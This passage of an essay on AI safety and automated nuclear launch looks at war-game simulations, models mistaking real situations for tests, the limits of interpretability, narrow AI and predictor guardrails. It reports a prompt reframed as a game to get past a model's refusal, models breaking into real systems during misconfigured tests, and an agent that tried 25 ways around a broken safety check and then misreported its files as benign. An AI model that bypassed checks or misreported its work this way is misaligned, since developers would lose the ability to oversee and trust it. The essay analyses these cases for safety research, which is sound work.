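Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Calling it a game was enough to get an answer. Answering is reasonable if it really is a game, since nobody dies, but the model can judge whether it is one only from the prompt.

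Suppose somebody connected Payne's simulation to real missiles without changing a word of the briefings. The models would receive the same text and could give the same orders, which would now kill millions of people. Such a system falls between the wired detector and a machine that knowingly kills. It can predict in detail what a nuclear strike does to a city, but it is wrong about where its own outputs go.

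In November 1979, NORAD's staff saw a simulated attack on their screens and had to work out that it was not real. A language model could instead mistake a real situation for a simulation, and its training may encourage this, because developers cannot test for catastrophic behaviour in the real world and so use invented scenarios. If 999 out of every 1,000 launch decisions that a model faces are tests, any particular one is probably a test. The model should still refuse to launch if a real launch would be more than about 1,000 times worse than spoiling a test. A model that acts on the more likely possibility will launch every time, including when the decision is real.

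In a less extreme case, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. The break-ins alone do not show how the models represented their targets. A model might have represented the organizations' computers as part of the exercise, and so been wrong about where its outputs went. It might also have had signs that the computers were real and continued anyway.

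These two possibilities call for different changes in training. A model that recognized a real target and continued needs a stronger aversion to harm. That aversion would not stop a model that expects no real harm, which instead needs to get better at recognizing when a target is real. But a properly isolated test network would have protected the organizations in both cases.

### What could an inspection find?

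Some AI safety researchers look inside a model for signs of danger, such as internal states that represent deception of its users or harm it predicts it will cause. If they applied this method to the wired detector, they could examine all of it in a few minutes. They would correctly find no deception or harmful intent, even though the detector could destroy a city.

This kind of inspection works only if the danger depends on the state the inspectors are looking for. This is reasonable to assume of an AI system that plots against people, because it would very likely need to predict what they will do. The assumption fails for a system that harms people without representing them, and it may fail for one that represents the harm but treats it as simulated. Even the variable for nuclear exchange that Wentworth, in *The Moonrise Problem*, hopes to find would indicate only whether a war had begun,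 not whether the system's own output was about to start one.

Peiris raises a different problem. Such tools examine a model at one moment, but the danger may build up over many. Her main example comes from an Anthropic safety report. While a model was moving some code for a developer, an automatic safety check that it needed for the job stopped working. Over about 70 steps, the model tried 25 ways of getting round the check instead of reporting the fault. It then told the developer the files it had created were "blocked or benign", although one of them would have let it run commands unchecked. When the developer pressed it, the model called its behaviour "exactly the wrong instinct".

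Anthropic concluded that the model had been trying to finish its task and had no hidden aim. The model could evidently recognize what was wrong with its behaviour, since it described the problem correctly afterwards, but as in the war games, this ability had not stopped it at any of the earlier steps.

Peiris argues that safety rules judge each action separately and miss where the actions are heading. Her examples only partly support this. A nuclear strike is alarming on its own, and so is an attempt to get round a safety check, so a strict rule about single actions could have caught both. Her argument is stronger for long tasks in which each step is harmless. She points out that existing monitors for sequences of actions rely on designers to list what can go wrong in advance. Missile warning systems have the same weakness. The designers of one had not anticipated that its radar would detect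 the moon rising over Norway, and the system mistook it for a missile attack.

The alternative is to judge the whole arrangement in which a system operates. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a system need not be conscious or hostile to be dangerous. Its effects depend on what it can do, what it is allowed to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. They propose tracing each step from an initial failure to a catastrophe and asking what could interrupt it. They do not estimate probabilities, and they warn that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole sequence.

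With the wired detector, sunlight can trigger a launch that nobody can stop. An inspector can work this out from the wiring diagram and a few lines of code, without first settling what the code represents. The same kind of inspection would have drawn attention to the single sensor that controlled the 737 MAX's software, and to any route from a test network to the internet.

Judging the arrangement gets harder as systems become more general. The detector has one output with one effect, whereas an AI agent that can write and run programs has more possible actions than anyone can list. Inspectors may also overlook an effect because they don't know it is possible. Restricting permissions helps with some of this, since inspectors don't need to predict what an agent would do with a password it never receives. Looking inside the model is still useful for the permissions the agent must have, because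 two agents with the same access may use it very differently.

### Keeping machines narrow

If knowledge of the world lets a machine bluff, threaten and plan, one response is to withhold that knowledge. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that developers should look harder for ways to build useful AI that does not model people. Such a system might still solve technical problems but would be much less able to manipulate anyone. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a related future with many specialized AI services, each performing a limited task, instead of one general agent pursuing its own goals.

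These proposals would remove several of the dangers in Payne's games. A system that represents only infrared light cannot build a reputation for honesty and then exploit it, and it cannot threaten a city it does not represent. It is also very unlikely to obtain weapons for itself. People can test a narrow system more thoroughly, because it has fewer kinds of input and output.

A missile detector wired directly to retaliation is about as narrow as a program can be, and it is still lethal. It also lacks the information needed to recognize a false alarm. A system with access to the news might have rated the 1960 alarm as less credible because Khrushchev was in New York. Narrowness is therefore a good safeguard when a program reports bright points to an officer who can find out the rest, but a poor one when the program acts by itself.

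Keeping knowledge of people out of a system may also be difficult. A program trained only on radar and satellite data might still learn, for example, that launches are rare on public holidays. Developers also have commercial reasons to build general systems, which can do more kinds of work.

### Predictors without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose almost the opposite in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would know a great deal about the world but would not choose actions to pursue a goal, so it should have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

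A Scientist AI would improve missile warning because it would consider alternatives to an attack. Given five bright points, it would assign probabilities to several explanations, perhaps including rockets, sunlight and a faulty sensor. It could take into account how rarely real attacks occur. It could also estimate how many people a retaliatory launch would kill, without having a preference about the outcome. It might still be wrong if none of its theories included the true cause of the light.

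The proposal does not control what people connect to the predictor. Somebody could add two lines of code:

```
if probability_of_attack > 0.9:
    relay = "closed"
```

The predictor would still have no goal, but the system would launch as automatically as the toy detector. Even if every probability were accurate, up to one launch in ten would be a mistake.

Predictions can also change what they predict. A government that prepares for a predicted attack may provoke one, so a predictor can help start a war even if it has no goal of doing so.

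Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if the probability was too high. A representation of harm would then directly control whether the agent could act, although the guardrail would have no preferences of its own. The guardrail might have stopped the agent in Anthropic's report from bypassing the safety check, unless the agent could bypass the guardrail too.

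A guardrail is harder to apply to a nuclear trigger. Every launch would kill a huge number of people, whether or not the enemy had attacked, so a strict guardrail would block them all, and a state that wanted automatic retaliation would not install it. The state might instead set the guardrail to block only mistaken launches, but the guardrail would then have to use the same sensors to determine whether the attack was real. It would still be safer as a veto than as a trigger, because a veto cannot start a war by launching missiles itself.
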